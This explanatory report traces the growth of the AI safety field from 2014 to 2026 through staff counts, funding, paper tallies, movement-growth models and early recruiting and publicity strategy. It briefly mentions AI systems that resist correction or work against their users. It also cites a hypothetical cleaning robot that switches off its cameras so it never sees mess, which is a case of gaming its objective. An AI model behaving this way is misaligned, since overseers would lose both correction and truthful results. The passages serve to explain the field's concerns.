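# How fast should AI safety grow? Changing views in the field, 2014 to 2026

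## What is the AI safety field, and how fast has it grown?

AI safety is research, policy and related work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, above all the loss of human control over it. People in the field worry most about AI systems that exceed human abilities, pursue goals nobody meant to give them, and resist correction. *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, a guide from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, adds the danger that a group of people could use AI to gain and keep unprecedented power. An earlier guide by Hilton for the same non-profit concentrated on "power-seeking AI", meaning systems that make plans and acquire influence to carry them out. The term usually excludes crashes of driverless cars and biased hiring software, but its boundary is loose, which is much of the reason the field is hard to measure.

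Some AI safety work is technical. Researchers study what happens inside a model (interpretability), test models for dangerous abilities, or look for training methods that make models behave as intended. The rest is policy, law, advocacy, and running the organisations that do all this. Field-building means recruiting, training, funding and connecting people so that the field can do more, while direct work is the research or policy itself. People who measure the field count full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time researchers count as one.

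### Where the people and the money came from

The field started in a few small institutes and online. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was founded in 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford ran from 2005 to 2024. Much of the early discussion took place on LessWrong, a forum about clear reasoning whose regulars became known as rationalists. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most, came to rank AI among the most neglected dangers and brought the field donors and recruits.

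Companies joined the field later. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of its early staff came from the AI safety community. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees and is listed on the stock market, and part of that community has turned against it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that the company is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

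The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It works with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). AI is only one of Coefficient Giving's causes; the $3.5 billion in that title is for global health. Of the safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences since 2019, 120 credit Open Philanthropy in their acknowledgements, and ten credit the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving published *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, in which it called the effort to reduce the risks "profoundly underfunded".

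Governments and AI companies pay for a good deal of the work as well, through salaries rather than grants.

### Four meanings of growth

When people in the field argue about growth, they may mean more researchers, more policy and support staff, more money, or more public supporters. These grow at different rates. A stock market listing can create billions of dollars for donors in a day, but training someone to direct research takes years. A public campaign can win an election without adding any researchers.

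Of the four, money is currently changing the fastest and is the hardest to measure. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported a projection by Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, that wealth from AI would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection covered giving to all causes and depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Anthropic did so in November 2026. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. The company was worth about $1 trillion in late November, which makes the 5% worth about $50 billion. Nobody yet knows how much of it will reach AI safety, or when. By comparison, a single $36 million grant supports Redwood Research, one of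 the field's better-known research groups.

The same money could shrink quickly. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, names the funders that matter as employees of the leading AI companies, the OpenAI Foundation, and the investors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. Chen suspects that all their fortunes depend heavily on the price of AI companies, and asks how likely those companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person Chen consulted relayed a 10% estimate from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher.

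Public support has no agreed measure. Surveys tend to find people more worried than excited about AI, but 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* acknowledges that they seldom ask about catastrophe. There are signs of organised support. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, described political committees that favour AI safety as "a major funding force" in American elections. These committees' chief opponent, a committee that launched with over $100 million, reported no new donations for the quarter. Counts of the field's staff include none of these donors, voters or protesters.

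### Counting the staff

Most statements about the size of the field are based on one person's spreadsheets. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in September 2025, with about 600 doing technical work and 500 doing non-technical work. In 2022, McAleese had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

McAleese searched for AI safety organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool. He then looked at each one's website, staff profiles and publications and made an informed guess at its FTEs, counting only staff who work on safety. The technical list had 70 organisations, 67 of them still active, with 604 FTEs in total. More than half have five people or fewer. The largest is a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 FTEs, followed by Anthropic with 40 and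 the testing organisation METR with 31. The largest non-technical employer is also a public body, the European AI Office, with 50.

McAleese then fitted curves to the yearly totals from 2010 to 2025. An exponential curve fitted technical work best, with the number of organisations growing 24% a year and FTEs growing 21%. A straight line fitted non-technical work well. The post gives a growth rate of about 30% a year for this work, which must be an average because linear growth has no constant percentage rate.

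These rates do not match the headline totals. Growing from 400 people to 1,100 in three years takes 40% growth a year, which doubles a field in about two years. At 21%, doubling takes more than three and a half years. The difference is partly because the 21% rate covers only technical work. The headline total for technical work grew from 300 to 600, or 26% a year, which is fairly close to 21%. The non-technical total grew from 100 to 500, or 71% a year, which raises the combined rate.

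But much of that jump comes from changes to the list. An appendix to the post compares the old and new datasets. The curve fitted in 2022 predicts 484 technical FTEs for 2025, a fifth fewer than the 604 on the new list. Some of the extra people were already working in the field in 2022 but weren't counted: the 2022 count included about 20 technical organisations, while the 2025 list contains 39 that already existed in 2022. Among the non-technical bodies, the estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge rose from about 4 people to 25.

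The new curves also use a different method to estimate past headcounts. In 2022 McAleese assumed that each organisation had grown steadily from its founding to its current size. The 2025 version gives every organisation its current size from the year it began, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind from 2010 onwards. That is too many, as McAleese agreed when a reader objected. Adding up the 2025 list in this way gives about 110 technical FTEs in 2017, but 80,000 Hours estimated that only a few dozen people worked full time on AI risk of any sort that year. Overcounting the early years makes the curve flatter and the growth rate lower.

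Adding up only the organisations on the 2025 list that existed in 2022 puts both years on the same basis. This table shows the result beside the headline figures.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, as estimated at the time | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical, as estimated at the time | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total, as estimated at the time | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |
| Technical, 2025 list for both years | 386 | 604 | 16% |
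| Non-technical, 2025 list for both years | 294 | 489 | 18% |
| Total, 2025 list for both years | 680 | 1,093 | 17% |

The 40% estimate is too high because it counts newly noticed organisations as new growth, while the 17% estimate is too low because it counts the 2025 staff of older organisations, such as Anthropic, as if they had already worked there in 2022. The number of people in dedicated AI safety jobs therefore probably grew by between 17% and 40% a year from 2022 to 2025. Any single figure within that range depends partly on the method used.

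One reader thought the newest points on the graphs looked like the top of an S-curve, where growth slows. McAleese attributed this to timing, since it was only September and organizations founded later that year could not yet be counted.

### Who counts as a member

A researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group at Berkeley, replied to McAleese that the post measures "the number of people working at AI safety organizations", not the size of the field. The researcher said that plenty of academics work on safety problems, some of them full time, in groups that don't use the AI safety label, and that the list was missing many Chinese institutes. It also had only 10 people from the researcher's own group, which the researcher would have counted as 18. McAleese accepted the main point, that the number of staff at AI safety organisations is a proxy for the size of a larger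 field.

The list also overcounts in places. A member of the Leverhulme Centre pointed out that its 25 FTEs cover a wide range of ethics and humanities research, and that perhaps a quarter of them work on the risks of highly advanced AI. Other broad institutes on the list are probably overcounted too. Still, undercounting looks like the bigger problem. Each time McAleese has revised the figures for past years, they have gone up, and one reader calculated that if this pattern holds, the 2025 total is 50 to 100% too low.

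Company staff are even harder to count. The technical list includes 90 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined, because it covers only teams that work on safety full time and publish safety research. Readers found this surprisingly low, but a broader definition has no obvious limit. An engineer who makes a commercial model refuse dangerous requests does safety work by most definitions, and also helps to sell the product. Counting all of Anthropic's employees, on the grounds that it calls itself a safety company, would make the field more than five times as large, and many people in the field would object to nearly every addition.

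Earlier counts had the same problem. In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working on catastrophic risk from AI, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 to 1,500. Hilton, who made the estimate, used a strict definition that excluded the months spent writing the guide to the problem.

Counting research papers avoids the question of labels, because a paper can be about safety no matter who employs its authors. The table shows safety papers among all those accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences.

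| Year | Safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

From 2022 to 2025 the number of safety papers rose about fifteenfold, while the staff of AI safety organisations less than tripled. Growth in the conferences explains a small part of the rise, since they more than doubled in size but the share of safety papers also rose sixfold. More of it came from researchers outside the field's own institutions taking up its subjects. The field's institutions publish more every year, but their share of the total is shrinking. In 2019 five of the nine papers had a link to a known AI safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers in 2026 whose full text was available.

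These numbers are approximate because a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted all 55,794 papers by title and abstract alone, and the line between safety and neighbouring subjects such as truthfulness or fairness is blurry. The check for links to organisations misses perhaps a tenth of them. Conference papers are also an unrepresentative sample of the work. Interpretability has 657 papers, while AI control, which asks how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users, has nine. People who work on AI control mostly publish preprints, reports and blog posts. Still, the count shows that a headcount of AI safety organisations leaves out most of the people who now write academic papers on the subject.

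The headcounts also leave out trainees. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, that about 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and only around 300 will complete fellowships for other kinds of work. One of the best-known programmes is MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors. If the estimate is right, fellowships will train twice as many people in 2026 as worked at AI safety organisations in 2025. The estimate doesn't show how much the field will grow, because fellowships last only a few months and nobody has good figures for how many fellows across all the programmes find work in the field afterwards.

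Another figure suggests that 1,100 was too low. BlueDot Impact, a seven-person organisation that teaches courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people, and 80,000 Hours writes that nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. They would make up almost all of a field of 1,100, so BlueDot probably uses a wider definition, or the field grew a good deal after September 2025, or both.

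There appears to be no newer count of the same kind as McAleese's, and no count of any kind from the second half of 2026. The most recent broad estimate is from May 2026, when 80,000 Hours wrote that "only a few thousand people" were focused on the most important challenges from AI. This is consistent with McAleese's figure once academics, more company staff and a year's growth are added. No earlier estimate used the same definition, so this one can't be used to calculate a growth rate. 80,000 Hours reports 3,000% growth from 2017 to 2025, or about 54% a year, but the starting figure comes from a different author who used a different method.

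People have argued in writing about how fast the field should grow since about 2014, with some urging caution and others calling for expansion throughout. Early advice favoured growing carefully. Calls to expand grew louder in 2021 and 2022, as funding rose, and in 2022 and 2023 people argued over recruiting aspiring researchers in large numbers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and during 2023 the risks of advanced AI became a mainstream political subject. By 2025 much of the discussion was about short timelines (the expectation that AI able to transform the world will arrive within a few years) and how much safety research AI systems could soon do themselves. In September 2026, while that discussion continued, the field's largest funder opened *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to start ambitious new AI safety projects.

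## When is recruiting people worth more than doing the work?

People who want to reduce the risks of AI can do research themselves or persuade others to do it. In *The haste consideration*, an essay for 80,000 Hours, Wage (2012) gave effective altruists an argument for persuading others first. He guessed that most committed altruists could, within two years, convince one person who would do at least as much good as they would. If he was right, an altruist who spends two years finding such a successor and then stops does at least as much good as one who does nothing useful for two years and then does good for the rest of a career, because the successor replaces everything the altruist would have done later. So the next two years could matter more than all the years after them.

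The comparison is true by definition because Wage assumes that the recruit is as good as the recruiter and would otherwise have done nothing altruistic. Recruiting looks even more valuable if every recruit also recruits someone else, so that the movement doubles every two years, but that is less plausible.

Tomasik pointed out in *The Haste Consideration, Revisited* that movements stop growing. He used an example about wealth, which he meant to apply to movements too, in which a quantity grows from 1 to 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36 and 46 and then stays at 50 for fifteen more periods. The total over all 23 periods is 884. Starting one period ahead, at 2 instead of 1, doubles the starting quantity but raises the total by only 5.5%, to 933, because it replaces the period at 1 with another at 50. Tomasik also calculated that if a movement had grown by 50% a year, a year's work in 1975 would have been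 worth 58 times as much as a year's work in 1985 and 191,751 times as much as one in 2005, which he found hard to believe. He allowed that haste could still be worthwhile if advanced AI arrived while a movement was growing steeply.

### Recruit first, research later

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2014) asked which kinds of work on existential risks do the most good early and which late. Existential risks are threats, such as human extinction, that would permanently ruin humanity's future.

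Ord's reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what would help. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then discover that AI wasn't the main danger, that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway.

Four other effects favour an early start. A movement heading the wrong way loses less if it changes course soon. Skills, influence and efficient organisations are useful for longer if people build them early. Recruits bring in more recruits, at least until the most easily reached people have joined, and Ord thought an early hour of movement building might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has serial depth, meaning each stage has to wait for the one before. Ord was least certain about serial depth,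 which has since become an objection to hiring large numbers of researchers at once.

The balance between these effects depends on how much time is left. Ord took his dates from a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked. The experts' median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and among leading AI researchers it was 2050. That left 25 to 35 years before most of the risk, long enough for nearsightedness to waste a lot of research and for recruiting to produce many times the work it took. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or on choosing a better direction could be worth ten times as much. He did not derive these figures from data. He advised putting more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade,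 and concentrating on specific research in the decades after that.

He thought rapid growth could bring in more noise than signal, change a movement's core values or make it more likely to collapse, so he did not recommend growing as fast as possible. Organisers would have to weigh these dangers against the benefits of growing sooner, but he gave no method for doing so.

Ord also wanted some research early on, because it could show whether the risk was credible, earn academic respect and give donors and recruits something to support. One reader replied that Ord was underrating early research. The reader wrote that people who only talk about research "attract people who like to talk about research", and that trying to solve a problem teaches things that planning can't.

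The two dates Ord used were the middle of a wide range. According to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, the experts also gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022, eight years after Ord's essay. Only 31% of the people contacted for the survey replied.

Uncertainty about when AI will arrive is a reason to do some research early. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Ord's colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that if AI arrives early, few people will have worked on making it safe by then, so each extra researcher makes more difference. People who join the field later can't help in that case.

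Cotton-Barratt compared research aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with research aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. He first estimated the direct value of the work, using the median of several guesses by researchers at the institute for each input. By these estimates, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, researchers could aim their work about 1.5 times as well at the nearer problem, and the later problem would eventually receive ten times as much work. He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total effort. An extra year of work is then worth ten times as much on a problem that gets a tenth of the effort. Multiplying 0.22 by 1.5 by 10 gives 3.3, so the direct value of research on early arrival was about three times as high.

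He then tried the opposite extreme, in which all work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially until AI arrives. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. The median guess was three times as much on late arrival, so the ratio becomes 0.22 times 3, or 0.66, which makes work on late arrival about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to be somewhere in between. The guesses varied widely, from 1.4 to 30 for the tenfold ratio. Using 1.4 instead of 10 cuts the first result from 3.3 to about 0.5, which reverses the ranking.

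Ord accepted the point in a note added to the end of his essay, calling it "a major additional reason in favour of early object-level work" (that is, direct work).

### What one recruit is worth

In May 2015 the same researcher published a model of how movements grow. *How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) describes each person by two quantities. Awareness is how much they know about a movement, and inclination is how much they like it, or would like it if they knew more. People with a lot of both make up the movement. People who know a lot about it but dislike it are its opponents, and they put others off.

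Cotton-Barratt expected a movement to end up in one of four states as awareness spreads. In saturation, it becomes large enough to do all the useful work, as when a fundraising drive meets its target. In collapse, people turn against it or lose interest; his example was Marxism. In controversy, almost everyone knows about the movement but opinion is divided, as it is on abortion. In acceptance, almost everyone agrees with it, as they do with keeping lead out of consumer products.

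He then compared publicity, such as a stunt that newspapers report, with advocacy, such as a persuasive opinion piece. Publicity makes many people aware of a movement, while advocacy reaches fewer people but leaves them better disposed towards it. In saturation and acceptance, the movement's final size is fixed and people can change only how soon it gets there, so publicity is often better. In controversy, the final size depends on what people think of the movement, so advocacy is probably better.

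The value of growing sooner is easy to calculate. Suppose a movement has 10,000 members, gains 10 a day and will eventually have 100,000. Recruiting 10 extra people puts it a day ahead of schedule. If it stays a day ahead all the way up, the effect is the same as having 90,000 extra people for one day, which is about 250 years of work, or 25 years for each of the 10 recruits. In general:

Years of work per recruit = (eventual size − current size) ÷ members gained per year

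Most of those 25 years are other people's work, done earlier because the movement is ahead of schedule. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the movement's final size, which nobody knows. One recruit is worth about 2.5 years of work if the movement will only reach 20,000 people, and about 2,500 years if it will reach 10 million. If AI arrives while the movement is still growing, the formula uses its size at that point instead of its eventual size. The estimate also only holds if the recruit moves the whole process of growth forward. Getting ten people who had almost joined already to fill in a form adds ten members, but Cotton-Barratt would discount their value by up to a factor of ten.

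A stunt can win recruits and still make the movement smaller in the end. In Cotton-Barratt's example, a movement of 10,000 is on course for a million members, and a stunt brings in 300 people at once but puts off 1% of everyone who might ever join. The stunt looks like a success at first because 1% of the current movement is only 100 people, but 1% of the full-size movement is 10,000. The 300 recruits bring growth forward by a month, which adds about 80,000 years of work. Having 10,000 fewer members means losing 10,000 years of work every year, so the loss overtakes the gain about eight years after the movement reaches full size and is more than twice the gain after twenty.

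Slight changes in a movement's appeal can have equally large effects, because the people who join come from the far end of the range of opinion. Suppose attitudes among a billion people follow a bell curve, and only people at least 3.8 standard deviations more favourable than average join, which gives the movement 72,000 members. If it becomes slightly more appealing and the threshold falls to 3.7, it gains another 35,000.

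Cotton-Barratt also estimated that a new member of the effective altruism movement was worth about $300,000 of direct work, and a noticeable improvement in one person's opinion about $150,000. The first figure assumed that the movement would eventually do $10 billion of work a year, averaged across possible outcomes, largely because he gave it a one-in-ten chance of reaching 50 million people or more. He wrote that the numbers were "basically pulled out of my head" and that he'd be mildly surprised if they were wrong by much more than a factor of ten. An early reader of his forum post wouldn't have been surprised by an error that large, doubted that the movement could get very large, and disagreed that improving opinions mattered more than raising awareness.

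The paper's main example was global poverty, where charities with proven methods already existed. Cotton-Barratt thought existential risk was different because a lack of credible research was holding back the field's growth. Doing research that clearly helped was therefore one of the best ways to attract people, even if other research would have had a bigger immediate effect. Ord also valued early research largely for the people and money it would bring in. For AI safety in 2015, recruiting and research were much less separate than the arithmetic implies.

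### The costs of a larger movement

In November 2017 Cotton-Barratt added a foreword about a consideration he had left out, that larger movements have to spend more effort on communication and coordination. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk, and twenty people form 190. Extra effort in the same area also brings diminishing returns, so doubling a movement may add much less than double the value. People also differ in how much they can contribute. The best movement might include most of those with a lot to offer and few others, so that they can still coordinate. For some problems that could mean quite a small community. He said he had missed this partly because work on global poverty benefits from more supporters even when it already has many.

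Diminishing returns alone greatly change the estimated value of a recruit. The table uses the same movement of 10,000 people gaining 10 a day. The middle column applies the original formula, with a little less rounding than Cotton-Barratt used. The last column shows the result if each doubling of the movement instead adds the same amount of value, which is close to what he assumed about research effort in his other 2015 paper. Both columns give the value of one recruit in years of work by a current member.

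| Eventual size | Every member adds the same value | Every doubling adds the same value |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 100,000 | 25 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 million | 2,700 years | 19 years |

Recruiting can still be the better choice in the last column, but only if it is quick enough. Finding a recruit worth six years of work is worthwhile if it takes an organiser one year, but not if it takes ten. The effort of coordination would lower the figures further.

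The eventual size of the AI safety field is also unknown. It had about 1,100 staff in 2025 and had been growing by somewhere between 17% and 40% a year, or roughly 190 to 440 people. By the original formula, one recruit is worth 20 to 48 years of work if the field levels off at 10,000 people, and 2.5 to 6 years if it levels off at 2,200.

### How the assumptions held up

Max Dalton, who then ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote in January 2022 that the thinking in Cotton-Barratt's paper had influenced a lot of community building, "mostly for better".

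But effective altruism grew more slowly than the early arguments had suggested it might. According to *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, a forum post from nine years after Wage's essay, the movement was growing by more than 50% a year around 2010 and by about 10% a year from 2018 to 2020. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt had thought it could have millions of members within twenty to fifty years. As one sign of growth, he mentioned that membership of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, was roughly doubling every year. Another eleven years of doubling would have made it about 2,000 times as large, but in March 2026 its co-founder Ord wrote in *Broad Timelines* that more than 10,000 people had joined since 2009. The forum post also reported that growth had tapered off in AI safety, but later staff counts show that it continued or picked up again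 there.

Recruits were also less adaptable than some organisers had hoped. Part of Ord's case for growth was that supporters, unlike specific research, can move to whatever turns out to matter most. The forum post found that effective altruists mostly kept the priorities they had joined with and complained when leaders changed the message. It also found that recruiting gets harder the longer someone does it, because people persuade their closest friends first, and suggested that some students should spend a month on it and others a year.

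One reader replied to *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* that recruiting can be worthwhile even if most recruits won't switch causes. Suppose a year of recruiting produces two years of other people's work. Five years later the organiser decides that a different cause is ten times as important, and only a quarter of the recruits agree. They contribute half a year of work on the better cause, which is worth five years on the old one, so recruiting beats spending the original year on the old cause. For simplicity, the reader left out the other recruits' year and a half of work on the old cause, which strengthens the case for recruiting. The author said this reply had changed their thinking a lot, but still considered recruiting a poor way to deal with uncertainty, partly because it takes up time that people could spend thinking.

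The original formula also gives a year of work the same value whenever it happens. Cotton-Barratt expected that dropping this assumption would probably favour direct work. Money is easier to save than people's time, but even for money, calculations have favoured spending soon. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3%.

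Ord now expects much less time before powerful AI than when he gave his advice. His median date for AI powerful enough to take over the world is 2038, close to the dates he used in 2014, but twelve years have passed since then. He gives such AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. He still thinks people working on AI risk probably underrate projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as building movements and founding research fields. He cites AI governance, which Allan Dafoe was trying to establish as a field about ten years ago and which now has hundreds of practitioners. But he also gives more weight to immediate direct work than he did in 2014, because he expects AI safety to be less neglected later.

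In January 2026 Toby Tremlett brought Ord's essay back to the attention of Effective Altruism Forum readers and polled them on whether effective altruists should have put more of the past decade's effort into growing their community and less into research. A poll of readers who choose to vote can't settle that question, but a few of them gave reasons. Mjreard leaned only slightly towards more growth, at 20% agreement, arguing that the movement still lacks the talent and power that big problems demand and that other projects had repeatedly taken people and money from successful recruiting efforts. Ulf Graf suggested working with the School for Moral Ambition, which had persuaded Harvard students to consider a meaningful career over a highly paid one. Clara Torres Latorre's answer depended largely on AI timelines, because people who expect dangerous AI soon seemed to have more influence on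 the discussion than their arguments justified.

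## Why did early groups recruit selectively and avoid publicity?

Between 2014 and 2020, several small, early AI safety groups explained in writing why they chose their recruits carefully and avoided journalists. They worried mostly about the press and the general public. They wanted many more scientists to work on the problem, and some of them worked hard to bring that about.

### A meeting without reporters

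In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit started the year before to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies, hosted about 80 people in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a weekend of discussion about the future of AI. In *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, the institute (2015) explained that it had kept the media out so that people could speak candidly, and that it would not share anyone's talk or statements without permission. According to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on LessWrong, the institute did not make the meeting public until it was over.

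Many of the guests had companies or scientific reputations to protect. The organising committee of eleven included all three founders of DeepMind, the AI company that Google had bought in 2014, and senior researchers from Google and Microsoft. One session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", was about whether AI might rapidly improve itself beyond human control. Shane Legg of DeepMind sat on its panel with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had been warning about this for years. Legg could discuss the idea there without newspapers quoting him.

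The institute was much less private afterwards. It published slides from the talks, a list of research priorities and an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. It also started a three-year grant programme for researchers, funded mostly by Elon Musk and partly by Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that many strong academics had applied. He added that Open Philanthropy would not have taken part if its own non-technical staff had had to choose the winners. A panel of experts chose them instead. The institute held a follow-up conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. All three co-founders of CSER, a Cambridge research centre, spoke there, and CSER (2017) reported that leaders in AI had again come together to discuss how to make the technology beneficial.

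Safety researchers also changed how they described the problem. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer, or switch off its cameras so it never sees any mess. They argued that researchers could study such accidents without invoking extreme scenarios, so a machine-learning researcher could work on the paper's five problems without holding any particular view on superintelligence. Within days, Karnofsky added a link to the paper to his own essay.

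### Ideas that lose their detail

Early groups avoided the press partly because ideas change as people pass them on. The Centre for Effective Altruism gave the fullest account of this worry. Kerry Vaughan (2017), in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, compared publicity to the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it passes along a line of players. Fidelity means how accurately a message survives. Vaughan thought that effective altruism's audience, unlike the players, usually heard the message correctly, but that a short message had to leave out most of the qualifications.

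Vaughan's main example was earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Whether this is a good idea depends on who would otherwise have taken the job, what else the person could do well and what they would learn. The philosopher William MacAskill had written a 15-page journal paper about it. Newspapers and magazines turned the idea into headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world.", and many more people read these than the paper.

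Vaughan proposed judging a way of spreading ideas by how many ideas it can cover, how much detail it allows, whether the setting makes people willing to change their minds, and whether speakers can correct misunderstandings as they go. A political argument on Twitter does badly on all four, while a long private conversation does well. Vaughan then added this to Cotton-Barratt's model of movement growth. When people who would like an idea if they understood it hear a crude version instead, they become aware of the movement without coming to like it, and some of them may never join.

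Vaughan also worried that retelling would dilute effective altruism's ideas. Effective altruists called a cause high-impact if it was large, neglected and probably solvable, and if strong arguments or evidence supported it. After enough retelling, the term might come to mean any cause with some evidence and a plausible project. Vaughan was unsure how serious this danger was, but the Centre for Effective Altruism still changed its strategy, partly because of the fidelity model. It moved from mass media, which had been one of its main tools, towards books, podcasts, conferences and local groups, and became more interested in making its ideas credible to academics.

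The argument is plausible, but Vaughan did not measure anything. The headlines show that journalists simplified earning to give, but not how many people were put off, or whether readers who joined because of an article understood less a year later than people who joined through a friend. The model also leaves out the size of the audience. A long conversation reaches one person and an article may reach a million, so an organiser needs some idea of how to weigh well-informed supporters against misinformed readers. Even so, a later critique, *Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong*, described the model as widely referenced among effective altruists.

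Karnofsky believed that by 2016 attempts to raise the profile of AI risk had already contributed to inaccurate press coverage, and that this could lead governments to regulate AI too early. He thought the AI systems of the time did a lot of good and posed few risks, so regulation might slow useful work or drive research underground or abroad. He was also wary of paying people to think and talk about the misuse of AI, because they would have an incentive to attract as much attention to it as possible.

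He was still interested in having Open Philanthropy fund institutions that could publicly analyse whether and when governments should step in, even if for the foreseeable future they only argued against it. The risks had already received so much attention that early regulation was a real possibility whatever Open Philanthropy did.

### Hostility from AI researchers

Karnofsky expected bad publicity to cause trouble with scientists too. Many AI researchers opposed regulation, and they might turn against the subject if they thought talk of risk was bringing regulation closer. He also warned that promoting particular lines of research without support from leading researchers might make others take safety work less seriously. The leading researchers were extremely busy, so it was difficult to get their advice.

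Some prominent researchers were already dismissive. *Superintelligence 29*, a post from an online reading group, quotes an interview with Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research. Ng said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He named Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun among researchers who had criticised the hype about superintelligence, and hoped everyone could finally "lay that argument to rest".

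Karnofsky's staff tried to find out how common this attitude was. They asked 35 AI researchers to talk, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and 25 agreed. About three-quarters of the conversations were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies. The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. Most of the researchers had not spent much time thinking about the risks, but those with views generally supported Open Philanthropy's plans. The sample probably made researchers look friendlier than they were, because a few well-known people who might have been very sceptical declined to talk. Still, most of those who talked seem to have been more uninterested in the risks than hostile, which was a reason to approach more researchers.

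Other writers worried about who would make the approach. The economist Robin Hanson, who had been on a panel in Puerto Rico, thought that having many fans as well as a few experts could be bad for AI risk as a subject. Contributors to the EA Forum later summarised the problem by saying that when many fans say foolish things about a subject, others find it harder to be taken seriously on it.

In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's director, thought that advocates also had to clarify their own ideas. He wrote that in 1998 even serious thinkers about advanced AI said things that now sound confused, and that trying to convert scientists would have achieved little because they "can smell nonsense". In his account, the idea of taking AI risk seriously began to spread among machine-learning researchers only after its main proponents had cleared up much of their confusion. By 2018, a 14-year-old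 could skip most of the old arguments by reading one book, *Superintelligence*.

### Recruits with the wrong motives

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) gave an early version of the fear that growth would attract the wrong people, though he favoured growth. He recommended that people who wanted to reduce the risks from AI mainly work out what would help and build a base of supporters and donors. Like Ord, he valued supporters because they could change what they worked on as knowledge improved.

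But Bostrom cared about who joined first. He wrote that early donors should be astute and altruistic, because they might be able to set the field's habits before "the usual venal interests" moved in. He thought it could be worth giving up some short-term technical progress to recruit people who truly cared about safety and wanted to find the truth. They would probably attract others like themselves.

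Bostrom used an imaginary AI project to explain what good judgment would require. The project has spent years and millions of dollars on a prototype that is starting to work and may soon be profitable. Then somebody discovers that a different approach would be slightly safer. Bostrom wanted a team that would give up its design rather than find reasons to doubt the discovery. People who had joined for money or prestige would have a lot to lose by switching. He also wanted people who could keep dangerous information secret, which he thought academics might find especially hard because they are used to publishing everything.

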